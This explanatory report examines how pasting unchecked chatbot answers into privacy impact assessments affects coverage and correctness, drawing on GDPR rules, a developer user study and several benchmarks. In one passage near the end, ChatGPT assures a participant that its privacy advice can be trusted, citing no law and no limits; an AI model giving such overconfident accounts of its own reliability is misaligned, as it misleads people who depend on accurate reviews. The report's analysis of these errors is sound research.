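# Copying unverified chatbot answers into privacy reviews: effects on coverage and correctness

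## What is a privacy review, and what can go wrong when a chatbot's answer is pasted into it?

A privacy review is a structured written assessment of how a system handles people's personal data, what could go wrong for them, and what the organisation will do about it. Organisations write these reviews for systems such as phone apps, hospital records and payroll software, ideally before launch, while the design is still easy to change. Some are legal requirements and others are company policy. Someone writing a review can now describe the product to a chatbot (a conversational program built on a large language model, or LLM, such as ChatGPT), ask for the privacy risks, and paste the answer into the document. If nobody checks the answer, the review's coverage and correctness depend on the model.

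This report repeatedly uses the legal terms "personal data" and "processing". The glossary in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Processing means doing anything with that data, from collecting it to destroying it.

The organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which EU law calls the controller, is responsible for the review. In a large company, a privacy team may write the text with engineers, but in a small one the job can fall to a developer with no privacy training. *PrivacyAkinator* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for novice developers, reports that many organisations, especially startups, see these assessments as a burden. That burden is a large part of why a chatbot is appealing for this work.

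### What EU law requires

The best-known privacy review is the data protection impact assessment, or DPIA. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires one when processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, as with large-scale use of health data. The Maltese regulator, the IDPC, explains in *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* that the controller must carry out the assessment before the processing begins.

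Article 35(7) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to contain at least four elements. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains what each involves in a guide to its new DPIA form, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026).

1. **A systematic description of the processing and its purposes.** The writer lists the data and follows it through collection, use, storage, sharing and deletion. The EDPB also wants an inventory of the assets that matter for risk, such as servers, software, staff with access and contracts with suppliers.
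2. **An assessment of necessity and proportionality.** Could the organisation reach the same goal with less intrusion? And do the benefits justify the intrusion that remains? The EDPB asks for evidence, for example on the alternatives the organisation considered and how well they would have worked.
3. **An assessment of the risks to people.** These are risks to the people in the data, which can differ a good deal from the risks to the company. The usual method multiplies the likelihood of an event by its severity, although a very severe harm may be unacceptable even when it is unlikely.
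4. **The measures that address those risks.** For each safeguard the writer states whether it is planned, partially implemented or implemented. Only a measure that works in the live system, with evidence, counts as implemented.

Within the third element, the EDPB separates risks that arise when something fails, such as a stolen password or an email to the wrong recipient, from risks that exist even if everything works as designed. Keeping data for too long is a risk of the second kind, because it can do harm without anyone making a mistake or breaking in. People who think of privacy mainly as security easily overlook these risks.

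The form also has space for the advice of the data protection officer (the organisation's internal adviser on privacy law), the views of the people affected, and approval by a responsible official. It ends in a decision to abandon the processing, consult the regulator, go ahead, or go ahead on conditions. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead, according to Thomas Helbing's legal guide, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*. The controller stays responsible even if another person or a chatbot drafted the text.

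### The rules as they stand in late 2026

The four elements have not changed, but the forms used to document them are changing. The EDPB adopted its template on 10 March 2026 and opened it to public comment until 9 June. The template is voluntary, and controllers may keep their preferred risk method, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). After the consultation, national regulators are to start adopting the template, either as their only form or as a master form that their own forms will conform to.

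A change to the law itself is further off. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposes simplifying EU digital law, including the GDPR. National regulators currently publish their own lists of processing that needs a DPIA. Under the proposal, the EDPB would draw up EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need one, along with a common template and methodology, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. In a joint statement (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, included the common templates and lists among the "steps in the right direction".

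The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it that day in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that negotiations between the institutions could start only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. The existing Article 35 applies until the institutions agree on a text and that text takes effect.

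A common template should make reviews more complete, since empty fields are easy to see, but it doesn't make the answers correct. A chatbot can fill in every field in a minute or so, and the review will look finished even if the answers are wrong.

### Reviews outside the GDPR

Reviews of this kind are generally called privacy impact assessments (PIAs), which is also the term US federal agencies use. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) explains that Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires these agencies to conduct PIAs for systems that collect personal information, and to publish them. Researchers can use the published PIAs to compare a model's list of risks with the one an agency's experts wrote. Some PIAs are light questionnaires and others are long reports.

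Two other aids come up often in research on privacy reviews. In 2019 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a method called PRAM, short for Privacy Risk Assessment Methodology. It is a set of four worksheets that an analyst uses to work from business goals through system design and risk ranking to the choice of safeguards. LINDDUN is a catalogue of privacy threats, such as linking records, identifying people and leaving them unaware of what happens to their data. An analyst checks a system's design against this catalogue.

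None of these methods guarantees careful work. Li and colleagues cite earlier research which found that PIAs were often checklists, closer to a compliance ritual than an analysis of risk. Some reviews were therefore superficial before people could paste in chatbot answers.

### Coverage and correctness

A privacy review can omit issues or make statements that are false or irrelevant, and it helps to measure these failures separately. Coverage is the share of the system's real privacy issues that appear in the review. Correctness is the share of the review's statements that are true and apply to the system. A review with a single accurate sentence has perfect correctness but almost no coverage. One that lists every risk in a textbook may have high coverage, but many of those risks will not apply to the system.

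Nobody has a complete list of the real issues in a system, so benchmarks use an expert's list in its place. Coverage then becomes recall, the share of the expert's items that the model found. Precision, the share of the model's items that match something on the expert's list, stands in for correctness. Suppose an expert lists ten risks, and a chatbot offers eight, of which four match four different risks on the expert's list. Recall is 4/10, or 0.4, and precision is 4/8, or 0.5. Many studies combine the two in a score called F1, their harmonic mean:

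F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives about 0.44 here. Because of the substitution, the benchmark counts a real risk as an error if the chatbot finds it but the expert overlooked it.

### Four failures in one paragraph

Take an invented fitness app. It records heart rate and running routes, and keeps the routes for three years. Some employers pay for their staff's subscriptions, and in return they receive a weekly activity report on each employee. The developer asks a chatbot for the risk section of a DPIA for "a fitness app that records runs and heart rate", mentions nothing else, and pastes in this answer:

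> In the event of a data breach, the company will notify the supervisory authority within the 96 hours that the GDPR allows. The app deletes location data after 30 days. Unauthorised access to personal data could harm users, so the company will apply appropriate technical and organisational measures.

The first sentence is legally false because the GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach to the regulator is 72 hours. The 96-hour figure comes from the Digital Omnibus, which is still a proposal, and a company that planned around it could report a day late.

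The second sentence is false because the system keeps routes for three years. A lawyer who knows the GDPR well could read it without suspicion, because a 30-day limit is lawful and plausible for a fitness app. Only someone who looks at the database settings or asks the engineers will find the error. Such mismatches also occur without chatbots. In *SoK*, a survey of 290 papers on privacy policies and similar public notices, Pan, LaChance and colleagues (2026) describe widespread gaps between what companies write and how their software behaves.

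The third sentence is true but too general, since it would be equally true of a dating site or a library catalogue. "Appropriate technical and organisational measures" is the GDPR's own wording for what a controller must have in place. The sentence repeats that duty without saying how the company will meet it, so an engineer could not build anything from it. Scores for coverage and correctness may not reflect this failure, because a vague item can still match an expert's. Zheng and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks also measure how specific a proposed safeguard is to the risk and the system.

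The only risks listed in the pasted answer are breaches and unauthorised access. The worst problem is missing: employers receive health-related data about their own staff, and a worker whose activity drops during an illness may suffer for it at work. This could happen even if nobody hacks the system and it works as intended. The EDPB lists workers among the dependent groups whose presence makes a risk more serious.

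### Why a chatbot produces them

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, then train it further to give answers that people find useful. The output is text that plausibly follows from the prompt. For well-known points of law, the plausible answer is usually also true, so chatbots are useful for this work. A plausible answer is more likely to be false where the law has changed or may soon change. In articles on the Omnibus, "GDPR", "breach" and "96 hours" appear close together, and a model can repeat the association but leave out that the 96-hour rule is not in force. A fluent statement that is false or has no source is usually called a hallucination; the standard example is an invented court case.

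The other failures in the fitness-app paragraph have more to do with the prompt. The developer wrote nothing about retention, but DPIAs normally contain a retention period, so the model filled in a typical figure. The prompt could have described thousands of products, so the most likely output was text that their reviews have in common. The model had no information about the employer reports. A strong model's answer might mention sharing with employers as a possibility, or include a question about who receives the data, but the model could not establish that this company sends the reports.

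Some chatbots can search the web, or read design documents and source code that a user gives them, which ought to reduce all four failures. How much this helps depends on what the files contain. A retention setting is probably somewhere in the code, but the agreement with the employers may exist only in a sales contract.

### Pasting, checking and over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong or incomplete when a check would have revealed the problem. One possible cause is automation bias, a tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own search for information or over evidence that contradicts it. A developer with a deadline in an hour may over-rely on a chatbot without this bias, because there is no time to look anything up.

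Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types. An error of commission comes from following wrong machine advice, as when the 30-day claim ends up in the DPIA. An error of omission comes from missing a problem because the machine did not point it out, as with the reports to employers. Omissions are probably harder to catch. A reader can check the 30-day claim against the database, but to find a risk that the DPIA leaves out, someone has to start from the system itself and trace where the data goes.

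Using a chatbot is different from pasting its answer unchecked. Verification means comparing a statement with something independent of the chatbot, such as the system's design, the text of the law or an expert's judgement. A developer verifying a chatbot's draft might look up the breach deadline, open the retention settings and ask the sales team who receives data. The review could keep much of the chatbot's wording and still rest on the developer's own knowledge of the product. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure may well reveal a mistake, but it does not count as verification. Rereading the draft to see whether it sounds right does not count either, because chatbots are especially good at producing text that sounds right.

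Readers can seldom tell from the finished document which of these things happened. To find out, researchers have to watch people write, or compare the submitted reviews with the chatbot's answers.

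## What happened when developers could use ChatGPT for a privacy review?

Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, watched 30 software professionals look for privacy problems in a fitness app, saved each person's conversation with ChatGPT, and analysed the document each person wrote. They wanted to know which privacy issues developers find with different sources, and what developers think of those sources. They had not set out to study copying, but some participants copied ChatGPT's answer straight into the document, and this had a large effect on the results.

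### The task

The researchers recruited freelancers through the hiring site Upwork. Their invitation described a study of information sources in software development and did not mention privacy, to avoid attracting mainly people interested in the subject. The 30 participants lived in 17 countries and had worked in their current field for an average of 8.5 years. Sixteen rated themselves as slightly or not at all knowledgeable about data privacy.

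Each participant read a description of a fictional fitness app, modelled on real ones such as Strava. The app records workouts and, optionally, health data such as blood pressure. It uses the data to make fitness recommendations, suggest products from the company's online shop and show personalised ads. The app runs on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and is available worldwide.

The researchers built ten privacy issues into this description, based on earlier research and real GDPR violations. A legal scholar with five years' experience as a data protection lawyer helped them identify the issues and match them with possible remedies. It is fairly easy to see that the app collects more data than it needs and that the company has set no limit on how long it keeps the data. Three other issues concern repurposing, which means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. For example,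 someone who records their heart rate to follow their training has not, by doing so, agreed to its use in advertising.

The participants then worked through three ten-minute rounds. In the first, they used only their own knowledge. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned half of them to the web and half to ChatGPT, and in the third the two groups swapped. Participants could use ChatGPT however they liked, through a paid account that the researchers had set not to retain earlier conversations.

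The participants thought aloud as they worked and wrote down the issues and measures they found. The resulting document resembles the risk and safeguard parts of a DPIA, but it had no systematic description of the processing or assessment of necessity, and no real users depended on it.

### How much each source added

After each round, the researchers assigned a code to every privacy issue and every measure in the document. The number of new codes showed how much the participant had added with that source.

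| Source | Mean new items | Median | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 5.23 | 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Web | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0 to 8 |
| ChatGPT | 9.87 | 4.5 | 0 to 74 |

On average, participants added almost twice as many items with ChatGPT as from their own knowledge, but the median was slightly lower with ChatGPT. A single very large number can pull up the mean while hardly affecting the median. Half of the participants added four items or fewer with ChatGPT, while one added 74, a quarter of all the items the 30 participants added in that round. Without that person, the mean drops from 9.87 to about 7.7.

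Horstmann and colleagues attribute the large numbers to participants who copied ChatGPT's responses and so "drastically increased the number of coded sections". They do not report how many of these 30 people did this. The figures suggest that a few copied heavily, but they cannot show how many copied only a little, because someone who pasted a single short paragraph could be anywhere in the distribution.

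The largest document also distorts a comparison between participants who knew more and less about privacy. Over all three rounds, the 14 people who rated their knowledge as moderate or better averaged 18.7 items, against 15.2 for the other 16, but their median was lower, at 11.5 against 13. One document in the first group had 78 items, and the published figures show that it is the one that gained 74 from ChatGPT. The heaviest user of ChatGPT's text was therefore not a self-described novice. Without that document, the group's average is about 14, so its higher average comes from one person's use of ChatGPT and is not evidence that knowledgeable developers write fuller reviews.

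The counts understate ChatGPT's contribution in one respect, because only new items counted and everyone had already written down the obvious points from their own knowledge before opening the chatbot. The second round allows a fairer comparison, because both groups started it with about five items each. In that round, people who used ChatGPT added a median of 6 items (mean 9.73), and people who used the web added a median of 3 (mean 2.4). The typical participant therefore also added more items with ChatGPT than with the web, though the advantage was much smaller than the means suggest.

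Ten minutes may also be too short for web research. Twenty-six participants read blog posts, and 17 looked at other companies' sites and privacy policies. Only seven visited a government website. A person has to find a page, read it and work out whether it applies, while ChatGPT produces a list at once. Web research might have produced better results if participants had been given an hour for each source.

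By the third round there was less left to find, and more than half of the people who used the web after ChatGPT added nothing new. They could have spent those ten minutes checking ChatGPT's claims, but their task was to find issues and measures. The researchers counted additions, so looking up a claim and deleting it would not have raised the count.

A review can list many items and still have poor coverage or correctness. The description contained ten planted issues, so most of the 74 items must have been measures, general suggestions or repeats. The researchers did not grade each item as true or false for this app. They concluded that when answers are copied, the issues and measures in the document become "highly dependent on the correctness of the AI's output".

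### What ChatGPT's answers covered

Because the researchers kept the conversations, they could also count how often each of the ten issues appeared in ChatGPT's answers. The table shows those counts beside the number of participants who wrote down each issue in any of the three rounds.

| Planted issue | ChatGPT conversations that raised it (of 30) | Participants who wrote it down (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
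| Collecting more data than necessary | 30 | 23 |
| Sharing data with the hosting provider | 25 | 13 |
| No retention period | 24 | 12 (as a measure) |
| Transfers outside the EU | 22 | 9 |
| Repurposing data for advertising | 17 | 1 |
| Processing data for personalised ads | 15 | 15 |
| Repurposing data for recommendations | 12 | 1 |
| Profiling | 10 | 4 |
| Sharing location data | 6 | 2 |
| Repurposing data to improve the app | 6 | 4 |

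Horstmann and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT offered generic good practice and rarely identified issues specific to the scenario unless a participant asked about them. The lower half of the table supports this better than the upper half. ChatGPT raised the missing retention period in 24 conversations and transfers abroad in 22. Both are real problems in this app, but they are also standard topics in GDPR advice, so a general answer about privacy is likely to include them for any product.

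Location sharing came up in only six conversations, although it may be the most dangerous issue on the list. One participant pointed out that others could use the data to follow a runner or find out where the runner lives. Data leaks and unauthorised access, which were not among the planted issues, came up in 28 conversations. The pasted fitness-app paragraph in the previous section has the same imbalance.

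These counts include any mention, even one with little detail. For example, the researchers quote an answer that dealt with targeted advertising by recommending that users be able to opt in or out of data sharing and personalised ads. That is reasonable advice for almost any app, but it doesn't show which of this app's data is used for ads, or whether that includes health data such as blood pressure.

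The proposed measures were often just as general. ChatGPT strongly recommended complying with the relevant legislation in 28 conversations and advised regular security or privacy audits in 25. It was sometimes more useful on transfers abroad. In nine conversations, it suggested Standard Contractual Clauses, the European Commission's model contract terms for sending personal data out of the EU. A developer could act on that suggestion with a lawyer or a supplier.

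ChatGPT also referred to the GDPR 128 times, California's consumer privacy act 91 times, and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, 53 times. HIPAA mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so it would not normally apply to a fitness app sold directly to the public. ChatGPT may have made that point in some of those 53 mentions. The researchers do not report how many mentions were correct, and a developer who pasted an answer without knowing the law could not have told whether it was correct.

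Part of the variation came from the prompts. Twenty-one participants gave ChatGPT the app's description or a summary of it. Eleven asked for general privacy information, such as typical worries with fitness trackers, and 14 asked about particular points, such as how to use personalised ads safely. ChatGPT discussed blockchain measures in only one conversation, in which the participant had pasted in an academic paper proposing blockchain as a remedy for privacy risks in fitness apps. When an issue is missing from a conversation, ChatGPT may have failed to spot it in the description, or the participant may never have supplied the description, and the published counts do not separate these cases.

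The model is also out of date. Horstmann and colleagues describe the account as "ChatGPT-4" without giving an exact version. GPT-4 was removed from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT*, and GPT-4o replaced it as the default. GPT-4o was retired from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A current model might well raise more of the ten issues, although Zheng and colleagues found that larger models and extra reasoning did not consistently improve privacy assessments. How people handled the answers depends less on the model than the counts do.

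### Issues that never reached the document

Copying carries a model's mistakes into a review, but the participants who did not copy everything left out valid points that ChatGPT had raised. Transfers outside the EU came up in 22 conversations, and 19 participants talked about the risks of sending data across borders, but only nine wrote the issue down. The gap was wider for repurposing data for ads and recommendations, which 21 participants discussed and only one recorded.

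Horstmann and colleagues suggest that participants may have had trouble understanding the information or relating it to the app. Repurposing is a plausible example, because recognizing it requires knowing that the GDPR ties data to the purpose for which a company collected it, and that a new purpose may need its own legal basis. Someone without that knowledge could read "The app recommends workouts" as an ordinary feature and miss the possible breach. Lack of time is another possible explanation, because participants had only ten minutes to read ChatGPT's answers, discuss them and write.

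Pasting ChatGPT's whole answer can cover more issues than selecting parts of it. If the answer mentions transfers abroad, pasting includes that issue in the review, while someone who keeps only the familiar points may leave it out. But pasting also copies every false or irrelevant statement in the answer. Selecting improves a review only if the person has some basis for deciding what to keep, and many of these participants had little.

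Some participants worked with the answers more actively. One described going through ChatGPT's list point by point, asking for measures for each item, reworking some of them and feeding the result back. This takes more effort than pasting and may produce a more detailed document, but all the information still comes from the same model, so a false statement could go uncorrected throughout.

### Mistrust and high ratings

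In a survey after the session, 22 of the 30 participants rated ChatGPT as very or extremely useful. Twenty said the same of online sources, and ten said the same of their own knowledge. ChatGPT's lead over online sources was small, but ten participants gave it the highest rating, compared with four for online sources.

They gave these ratings despite a general mistrust of the assistant's accuracy. The paper does not quantify that mistrust, but the interviews show how it fits with the ratings. Fourteen participants said they preferred AI assistants for privacy research, mostly for their speed, clear structure and ease of use. One felt "really lost" online and more confident in ChatGPT's solutions. Seven preferred online sources, mainly because they trusted them more. A person with ten minutes to fill a page can find a source useful while doubting its accuracy.

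Nineteen participants had used such tools for privacy questions in real life or said they would. Seventeen imagined combining all three sources. How well this guards against errors depends on how independent the sources are. One participant noticed that a web page made the same recommendations as ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had taken them from that page. If the guess was right, their agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct.

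Another participant asked ChatGPT whether its privacy advice could be trusted. The reply began, "Yes, you can trust these suggestions regarding data privacy", then said they were based on accepted standards, best practices and regulatory frameworks. It named no law that the participant could look up, gave no other evidence, and did not mention that the advice might not fit the app.

Horstmann and colleagues recommend that AI assistants state their limits clearly, and that developers verify the content and consult other reliable sources. They also want companies to encourage contact with privacy experts. Making an expert available may not be enough, because developers in an earlier laboratory study by some of the same researchers were reluctant to consult the privacy expert they had access to. A chatbot can be used without an appointment, and one participant remarked that people used to rely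 on experts more.

Three of the researchers also took their findings to the EDPB when it asked the public which templates would help organisations comply with the GDPR. *EDPB Public Consultation* (Horstmann, Naiakshina and Santos, 2025) reported that developers prefer LLMs to other online sources of privacy information, such as forums. The researchers recommended that templates warn developers to assess that information critically and show them common errors and pitfalls. They also asked for good and bad examples, because developers are often unsure whether the privacy information they find applies to their own product.

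## How complete and correct are AI answers to privacy questions?

Each developer in the ChatGPT study wrote different prompts and kept different parts of the answers, so the results reflect both the model's performance and the developer's. Other researchers have tested models alone by giving them a fixed description of a system and comparing the raw output with an expert-made list. In the two tests that measured coverage this way, plain prompting covered roughly half of the experts' items at best. Errors about the law are less frequent, at least for the GDPR, but a long answer contains many legal statements, and a single wrong one can mislead a reader.

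### How PIA-Bench tests a model

PIA-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released in September 2026, compares models with the PIAs that US federal agencies publish. The researchers collected 499 PIAs from five agencies. A fair test has to hide the agency's own analysis from the model, but most PIAs mix the description of the system with the discussion of its risks. The researchers used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to sort the PIAs by how cleanly the two could be separated, and kept 73. Of these, 45 came from the Department of Agriculture and 25 from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so the results mostly reflect how two agencies write PIAs.

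GPT-5.4 then marked the passages in which an agency stated a privacy risk or a mitigation (a measure that reduces a risk). The resulting reference list contains 451 risk passages and 831 mitigation passages. The researchers checked the marking against human annotations of 151 sections of text. In those sections, GPT-5.4 had marked 96% of the passages that people marked, and no others.

The models under test saw only the description of each system, arranged under eight headings such as purpose, types of information, recipients and retention. They had to list up to ten risks and up to ten mitigations, most important first. Another model, GPT-5.5, acted as judge and matched these items with the agency's. It could use each item only once and could match two items only if they named the same specific issue. Its instructions included "when in doubt, do not match".

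The researchers ran the test on five models, using both a plain prompt and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They ran each combination of model and prompt three times and averaged the scores.

### What a score of 0.40 means

GPT-5.4 mini had the highest F1 scores, at 0.40 for risks and 0.42 for mitigations. The table shows each model's results on risks with the step-by-step prompt.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
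|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

If an agency listed ten risks, GPT-5.4 mini would typically find about four, and more than half of the risks it gave would match nothing on the agency's list. Models with similar F1 scores can fail in different ways. Over half of the risks Qwen2.5-14B gave matched, but they covered only about a quarter of the agency's list. Llama-3.1-8B covered nearly half of the list but added many more unmatched items. Someone who pasted Qwen's answer into a review would mostly be missing risks, while Llama's answer would leave them with more to delete.

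Some of any score comes from language that all PIAs share. To estimate how much, Zheng and colleagues scored the real analysis of a different, randomly chosen system as if it were the answer. It got an F1 of about 0.19, so an expert review of the wrong system scores almost half as high as the best model. Generic privacy text can therefore do misleadingly well on a benchmark, and probably with a hurried reader too.

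A risk that does not match the reference list can still be real, so the low precision figures do not mean that more than half of the models' risks were false. The agency may have known about an unmatched risk and left it out of a public document. The list also contains only what the agency presented as a risk or as a response to one. If a PIA mentions encryption as an ordinary feature of the system, the list omits it, and a model that sensibly recommends encryption may get no credit. Recall is also artificially limited, because the 73 PIAs average about 11 mitigation passages each but a model could list only ten. Even a perfect answer would miss some items in the longer documents.

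Nobody has scored a second human expert under these rules either. Two privacy officers who assessed the same system separately would probably produce different lists, so it is hard to say how far 0.40 is from good professional work. The scores could also overstate the models' ability, because the PIAs are public and the models may have seen some of them in training.

The choice of models matters more than any of this. Four of the five are open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough to run on a good desktop computer, and the fifth is a cheap version of GPT-5.4. Zheng and colleagues conclude that current LLMs are not yet suitable for automating formal PIAs. Their results support that conclusion for small and cheap models but don't show whether it holds for large ones.

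### Which issues models find and which they miss

Zheng and colleagues also sorted the agencies' risks by topic and counted how often the models missed each one. The most common topic was security compromise and unauthorised access, which covered about a third of the risks, and the models missed 30.5% of these. They missed 91.2% of the risks about barriers to access, correction, challenge or redress, such as when someone cannot find out what an agency holds about them or get a mistake corrected. These rates pool all five models and both prompts, so the best model alone would probably have missed fewer risks, and the gap between the topics is more useful than the rates themselves.

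Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because the prompt asked for a quotation from the description as evidence for every risk. A sentence about a database that many employees can open is easy to quote, but a redress risk often consists of something missing, such as a procedure for correcting records, so there may be no sentence to quote.

Li and colleagues found a similar weakness with different models and a different kind of reference list. To test their tool, PrivacyAkinator, they chose 30 real data practices that had led to privacy incidents or public anger, such as Zoom's tracking of whether attendees were paying attention. Eleven students with research training in usable privacy listed the design decisions that affected people's privacy in each case, and two researchers with more experience selected the key ones. For comparison, the team prompted three ordinary models to write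 20 questions about each case. The table shows the percentage of key decisions those questions covered.

| Kind of decision | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 76 | 63 | 78 |
| Storage | 56 | 55 | 75 |
| Collection | 60 | 61 | 65 |
| Notice | 54 | 69 | 60 |
| Audit | 40 | 94 | 53 |
| Access | 46 | 54 | 60 |
| Control | 41 | 62 | 60 |
| Processing | 38 | 55 | 54 |
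| Sharing | 44 | 43 | 49 |
| Requests | 30 | 41 | 41 |
| **Overall** | **44** | **54** | **55** |

All three models did worst on requests, where people ask a company to do something with their data, such as delete it. Based on the published percentages, this category may have included as few as nine decisions, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the result agrees with the 91.2% in PIA-Bench. Each model covered less than half of the decisions about sharing, the category that included the worst problem in the fitness-app example.

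Models were also better at raising a subject than at getting it right. A model got credit for covering storage if it asked how long the company keeps the data. When Li and colleagues counted only the choices the company had actually made, coverage fell to between 21% and 43%.

The researchers' own tool covered 94% of the key decisions when they answered its questions themselves. It runs on Claude 3.7, which covered 54% on its own, so the model could raise most of these subjects once software led it through them. The comparison somewhat favors the tool, because the team drew its list of design decisions partly from news articles about privacy and took some of the test cases from news reports.

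In a third test, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, had five models write whole DPIAs for an invented scenario, 20 times at each of four levels of instruction. They then checked which required fields were present. The DPIAs, the newest of them written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, always included categories of data, categories of people, identified risks and technical measures. They often left out people's rights over their data, storage limits, data minimisation and residual risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards, and the duty to consult the regulator depends on it.

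The content also changed from one run to the next. Bücheler and colleagues gave each model a consistency score, where 1 means every repeat contained the same fields. With the text of Article 35(7) in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 and GPT-4o scored 0.49. Two people who entered the same product description could therefore get reviews with different sections. Both models scored 0.77 when the prompt spelled out 21 required items, including retention and residual risk. Article 35(7) is short, and much of what a good DPIA contains comes from other parts of the GDPR, so a detailed form probably helps a model as much as a person. However, the researchers counted fields, so these scores don't show whether the contents were correct.

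Together, these tests suggest that models are usually reliable on security threats, the types of data involved and standard safeguards such as encryption. They do fairly well on consent. They are unreliable on who receives the data and worst on how people can later see it, correct it, have it deleted or complain. Retention falls in between. ChatGPT raised it in most of the developers' conversations, and the three models in the PrivacyAkinator test covered 55% to 75% of storage decisions, but the DPIAs often left out storage limits.

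Again, this is probably because models reproduce what most privacy documents have in common, while a farmer's chance of correcting a loan record depends on how one office works. This would also explain why every model in PIA-Bench scored at least as well on mitigations as on risks, since agencies reuse the same few controls.

### Giving the model a list of threats

If models miss subjects that nobody prompts them for, one remedy is to prompt for each subject in turn. The LINDDUN catalogue suits this because it divides privacy threats into seven categories: linking, identifying, non-repudiation (being unable to deny an action), detecting, disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance.

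*PILLAR* (Mollaeefar, Bissoli and Ranise, 2024) describes an early tool that uses an LLM to look for privacy threats in an application. The user enters a description of the application or a diagram of its data flows. In the simplest mode, a single prompt covers all the threat categories, and the tool's developers called the output "generally unspecific". A second mode copies LINDDUN GO, a card game for teams in which each card describes a common threat. The model takes one card at a time, decides whether that threat exists in the system, and gives a reason. In a variant, several copies of the model play different experts, such as a developer and a privacy specialist, and discuss each card over several rounds.

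In *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026) compared the single-model and group versions across many models and report that group discussion can make the results more accurate and complete. Models running on an organisation's own computers could match those in the cloud, which matters to a company that does not want to send an unreleased design to an outside provider.

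Results are less encouraging when AI output is compared with the work of human experts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) used six tools to generate 56 threat models for two systems with biometric login, and compared them with the work of human novices and experts. The output somewhat resembled the human lists, but performance was low, especially on threats the experts had found. The choice of prompting method mattered about as much as the choice of model. The study covers threat modelling in general, so its evidence about privacy is indirect.

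A catalogue also limits the answer to what it lists. LINDDUN has no entry for some attacks on AI systems, such as working out from a model's behaviour whether a person's record was in its training data. *PriMod4AI* (2026) describes a tool that adds a second catalogue for such attacks. No catalogue can supply facts that the prompt left out, such as the fitness app's reports to employers.

### False legal statements and invented citations

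A privacy review also makes statements about the law, which researchers can check more directly by comparing them with the law's text. The simplest test is whether a model can name the article that covers a subject. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, tested three free models this way on the GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The models named the right article 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR, but only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law, where most of the wrong answers cited a real article about something else.

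Asking in Arabic or English made no consistent difference, so the gap between the two laws more likely comes from how much text about each was in the training data. If so, answers about any recent or little-discussed privacy law would be risky to rely on. On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the correct one, which made them hard to spot. The models gave 91% of their invented citations a confidence score of 0.8 or more out of 1, so checking those scores would have caught few of them. Usage limits on the free models stopped Alrajeh at 372 of 720 planned answers, but the gap between the two laws is too large to be explained by the missing answers.

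Some questions in the test had no correct article to cite. For example, Saudi Arabia's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach is in the regulations that implement the law, not in the law itself. The models cited an article anyway in six of nine answers to these questions. The 96-hour deadline in the fitness-app paragraph is a similar mistake.

Explaining the law is harder for a language model than citing an article of it, even when the model is given the text. Many legal tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant extracts to a language model, which then writes an answer from them. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight RAG systems built for research on 149 questions about the GDPR. They split each answer into claims and checked each one against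 the evidence.

Between 20% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. The rate per claim was much lower. In one of the best systems, which combined GPT-5 with a keyword search, only 1.5% of claims were unsupported, but its answers averaged about 18 claims, so one answer in five contained an unsupported one. A DPIA is longer than any of these answers. At a similar error rate, a draft with a hundred legal claims would contain one or two unsupported ones.

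An unsupported claim may still be true. When Das and colleagues counted only claims that contradicted the evidence, they found them in 5% to 24% of answers, depending on the system. The lowest figure came from GPT-5 with a different search method. That system made unsupported claims in 36% of its answers, so most of what it added was material a lawyer would have to look up, and outright errors were rare.

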